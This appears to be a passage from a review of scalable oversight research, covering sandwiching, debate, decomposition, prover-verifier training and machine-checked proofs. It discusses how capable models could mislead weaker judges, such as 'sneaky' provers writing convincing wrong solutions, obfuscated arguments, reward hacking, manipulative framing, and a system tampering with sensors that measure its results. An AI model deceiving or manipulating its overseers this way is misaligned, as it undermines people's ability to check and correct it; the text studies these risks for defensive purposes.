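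The results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues removed one person from each group who, working alone, had done better than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. People were sometimes wrong without realising it. When the weighted vote on exam questions reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time.

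The improvement may also have required little skill at judging the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. With this strategy, the person scores 72% without evaluating any arguments. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the person scores 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone.

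Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help less. They gave 192 people two-option questions about medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got three questions the model had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying its original answers.

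Even so, 72 of the 192 people correctly answered the question that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. Some people can therefore get the right answer by questioning a model on a subject they don't know, but only about a fifth of people did so in this experiment.

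Sandwiching relies on experts to check the answers that non-experts get from a model, and it loses that check once the model is better than every expert. If non-experts and experts then disagree, the non-experts' answers may be better in ways the experts can't recognise. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that an oversight method works.

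Cotra hopes that a method that works for people at several levels of ability, in several subjects, will keep working when the model becomes slightly more capable than the best of them. This is reasonable when the gap is small, but the evidence gets weaker as the gap grows. People could also wait and judge a model by results, such as the returns on the shares it picks. Cotra thinks this only postpones the problem, since a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure results. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens, so Google DeepMind's approach uses AI to help supervise AI.

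### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Neither can safely make a false claim if the other can expose it. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers can create an artificial knowledge gap by hiding something from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In a comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues,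 2024) repeated this with language models as debaters.

Two later experiments did not use a hidden story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Where the table shows two figures, they are the judges' accuracy before and after.

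| Experiment | Debaters | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who saw no arguments scored 60%. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The debate result is encouraging because a method for supervising stronger models should improve as the models do.

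The judges didn't need to know the story, but they did need attention, patience and a willingness to give up a first impression. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 38% of them the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, in 29% the dishonest side had exploited a false intuition, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The honest debater needed skill too. In 46% of these debates, that debater had failed to use important evidence.

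Much of the success with stories came from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. When a judge hasn't seen the text, the missing knowledge is also unusually easy to supply, because a debater can quote the right sentence. A model that is better than its judge at reasoning about proteins may have no such sentence to quote.

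The newer experiments are closer to that situation, and their results are weaker. Rahman and colleagues' judges improved by about seven points with debate, whatever they had believed at the start. But the sceptics also improved by five points with a single adviser, and for them the difference between the two methods was not significant. Carro and colleagues' judges improved by a statistically significant 16 points, but they started ten points below the group with a single adviser, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged these debates, which is few enough that a final score of 57.6% is compatible with guessing.

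Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Not every form of debate works. A single pair of opposing arguments made no significant difference to DeepMind's fact-checkers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews a comparison by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best among several oversight methods, but all of the methods, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

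These experiments all tested whether debate helps a judge, and none trained a model on people's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models exploit the judge's mistakes less, but its judges were AI systems. Results may not carry over between human and AI judges. The effect of debate seemed to differ even between two AI judges in Carro and colleagues' tests, where it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%.

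### Judging small parts

Decomposition splits a question into parts small enough for a person to judge, so someone who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to follow each step. Suppose a model reviews 40 trials and concludes that a drug prevents strokes. One person can check whether a trial reports the number the model quotes, another whether the patients had the condition in question, and a third whether the average is correct, even if none of them could write the review.

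In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to train a model to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. People could judge a summary at any level by comparing it with the shorter texts it was based on, without reading the novel. But the finished summaries often read like lists of events, missing the connections that make a plot even when each part was accurate.

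Careless mistakes are a smaller problem than one might expect. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and people judge each one correctly 99% of the time. If one step is wrong, they catch it 99% of the time. If all the steps are right, however, the chance that people accept every one is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

Random mistakes mostly cause false alarms, which a second person can clear up. A wrong but persuasive step is more dangerous, because the second person is likely to accept it too.

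Somebody also has to decide whether the parts together support the conclusion. Two pieces of a program can each be secure but create a vulnerability when they run together. In the drug review, every check could pass even if the model had left out ten trials with bad results. Noticing such problems requires an overview of the subject, which the people judging small parts lack.

Debate and decomposition can work together. In the original debate proposal, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point for the judge to settle. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the critic repeatedly picks the half that contains the mistake, ten choices are enough to isolate a single step. The judge then needs to understand only that step, but the critic has to know where the mistake is. A long argument can be wrong in a way that neither debater can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument.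 Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed a version of debate meant to reduce this problem, though the work is theoretical.

### Answers written to be checked

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. A large model wrote solutions, and a much smaller one learned to predict whether they were correct. The large model was rewarded for convincing the small one, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the small model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

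As training went on, people with little time also found the helpful solutions easier to judge, although only the small model had served as the checker in training. They got worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Training a model to convince a checker can therefore make its answers clearer or more deceptive, depending on whether the model also has to be right.

The clearer model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Whether the clearer model is still the better choice depends on how many of its answers people check. Suppose a model trained only to be correct gets 90 of 100 answers right, and people miss seven of its ten mistakes. A clearer model gets 85 right, but people miss only three of its 15 mistakes. The clearer model is safer if people check every answer, but worse if nobody does, because all 15 mistakes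 then go uncaught instead of ten.

The reader still needs to know enough of the subject to follow a clear solution. The method also needs an answer key during training, because without one the developer can't tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones. On problems that nobody can solve, a developer would have to hope that a model trained on problems with known answers still writes clearly and correctly.

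### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people can leave checking the reasoning entirely to a computer. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. The result doesn't depend on how long the proof is, how persuasive it sounds, or whether a person or a model wrote it.

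In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, a version in Lean was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October. Because a computer can check the Lean version, a reader who can't follow the argument can still rely on the proof.

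Lean can't check whether a theorem states what people intended. Suppose somebody wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If their definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number, the theorem becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, which would be correct but wouldn't prove the intended statement. Lean would also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction, but that theorem would apply to nothing.

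A mathematician who checks a machine-written theorem in Lean has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and make sure that the proof doesn't assume an extra axiom. They also have to know Lean's conventions, which can mislead people. For example, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. In the statement of local smoothing, a mistake in the permitted range of one exponent could turn the conjecture into a weaker result. These checks take expertise, but far less work than checking the proof, and the expert doesn't have to be as good a mathematician as the model.

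The same approach works for some software, if somebody can state exactly what the program should do. It is easy to leave out a requirement. If the description of a name-sorting program requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that deletes all the names satisfies it. The description must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. For a large program, writing a complete description can take as much work as writing the program itself. Nobody knows how to write one for good medical advice or a fair employment contract.

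Even in mathematics, people may want more than a verified theorem. Terence Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will replace this process. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

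Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI system's proof may also take many people.

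People can also come to understand a proof after a machine has checked it. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers, and the proof assistant Lean verified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had since gone through the proof and understood it.

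The disagreement matters for feedback because Lean can't check whether a proof is illuminating. A developer who wants models to explain mathematics well, or to choose problems worth solving, still needs mathematicians to judge how well they do. Mathematicians can judge this only for proofs they have understood, so a machine check doesn't make this feedback easier to give.

### Who decides what is good?

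A person's say in questions of value doesn't depend on knowing more than the model. Coyne calls this authority. A patient, for example, can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. A model might predict a new dam's effects more accurately than any planner, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide whether cheaper electricity is worth a flooded valley. The people who live there have a claim to decide even if they know nothing about dams.

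One objection is that residents still need to understand the consequences. If they approve the dam without knowing that it will destroy their fishery, they haven't really accepted that loss. A reader's comment on Cotra's post compares the situation to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually get a much better contract, and argues that people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

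The comparison is a fair warning, but most people who hire lawyers are better off for it. The owner needs to know what would happen if a supplier delivered late or a partner left, but doesn't need to be able to draft a clause. A good lawyer can explain those consequences in ordinary language. Similarly, a patient needs to know what an operation is likely to do to them, but not how to perform it.

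It is harder to ask about consequences that nobody thought of. Another comment on the post points out that most human values are so obvious that people never state them. For example, nobody tells a builder not to flood the house while filling a bucket. A list of principles that people have approved will therefore leave out many values, and people may notice that one is missing only when they see a concrete plan that violates it. So it is safer to ask people about specific outcomes as well as general rules.

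A model can also influence people's choice by how it describes the options. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters could persuade a judge to accept a framing of a question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. This could happen even if every statement is true. Residents may vote differently on a dam described as "jobs for 400 families" than on the same dam described as "the end of the fishery", although it brings both. A developer could test for this by giving similar groups different accurate descriptions of one plan. If their choices differ a lot, the vote reflects the description more than what people want. The developer could also ask people to explain the main consequences in their own words before they decide, and have a second model look for consequences that the first left out.

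These precautions help only if the model predicts the consequences correctly. Whether the dam will destroy the fishery is a question of fact, and if no expert can check the model's forecast, the residents can't either. They have to rely on a debate between models, on checks of the forecast's separate parts, or on how accurate the model's earlier forecasts were. People can keep the right to decide without knowing as much as the model, but they can decide well only if at least one of these methods gives them an accurate account of what each choice would do.
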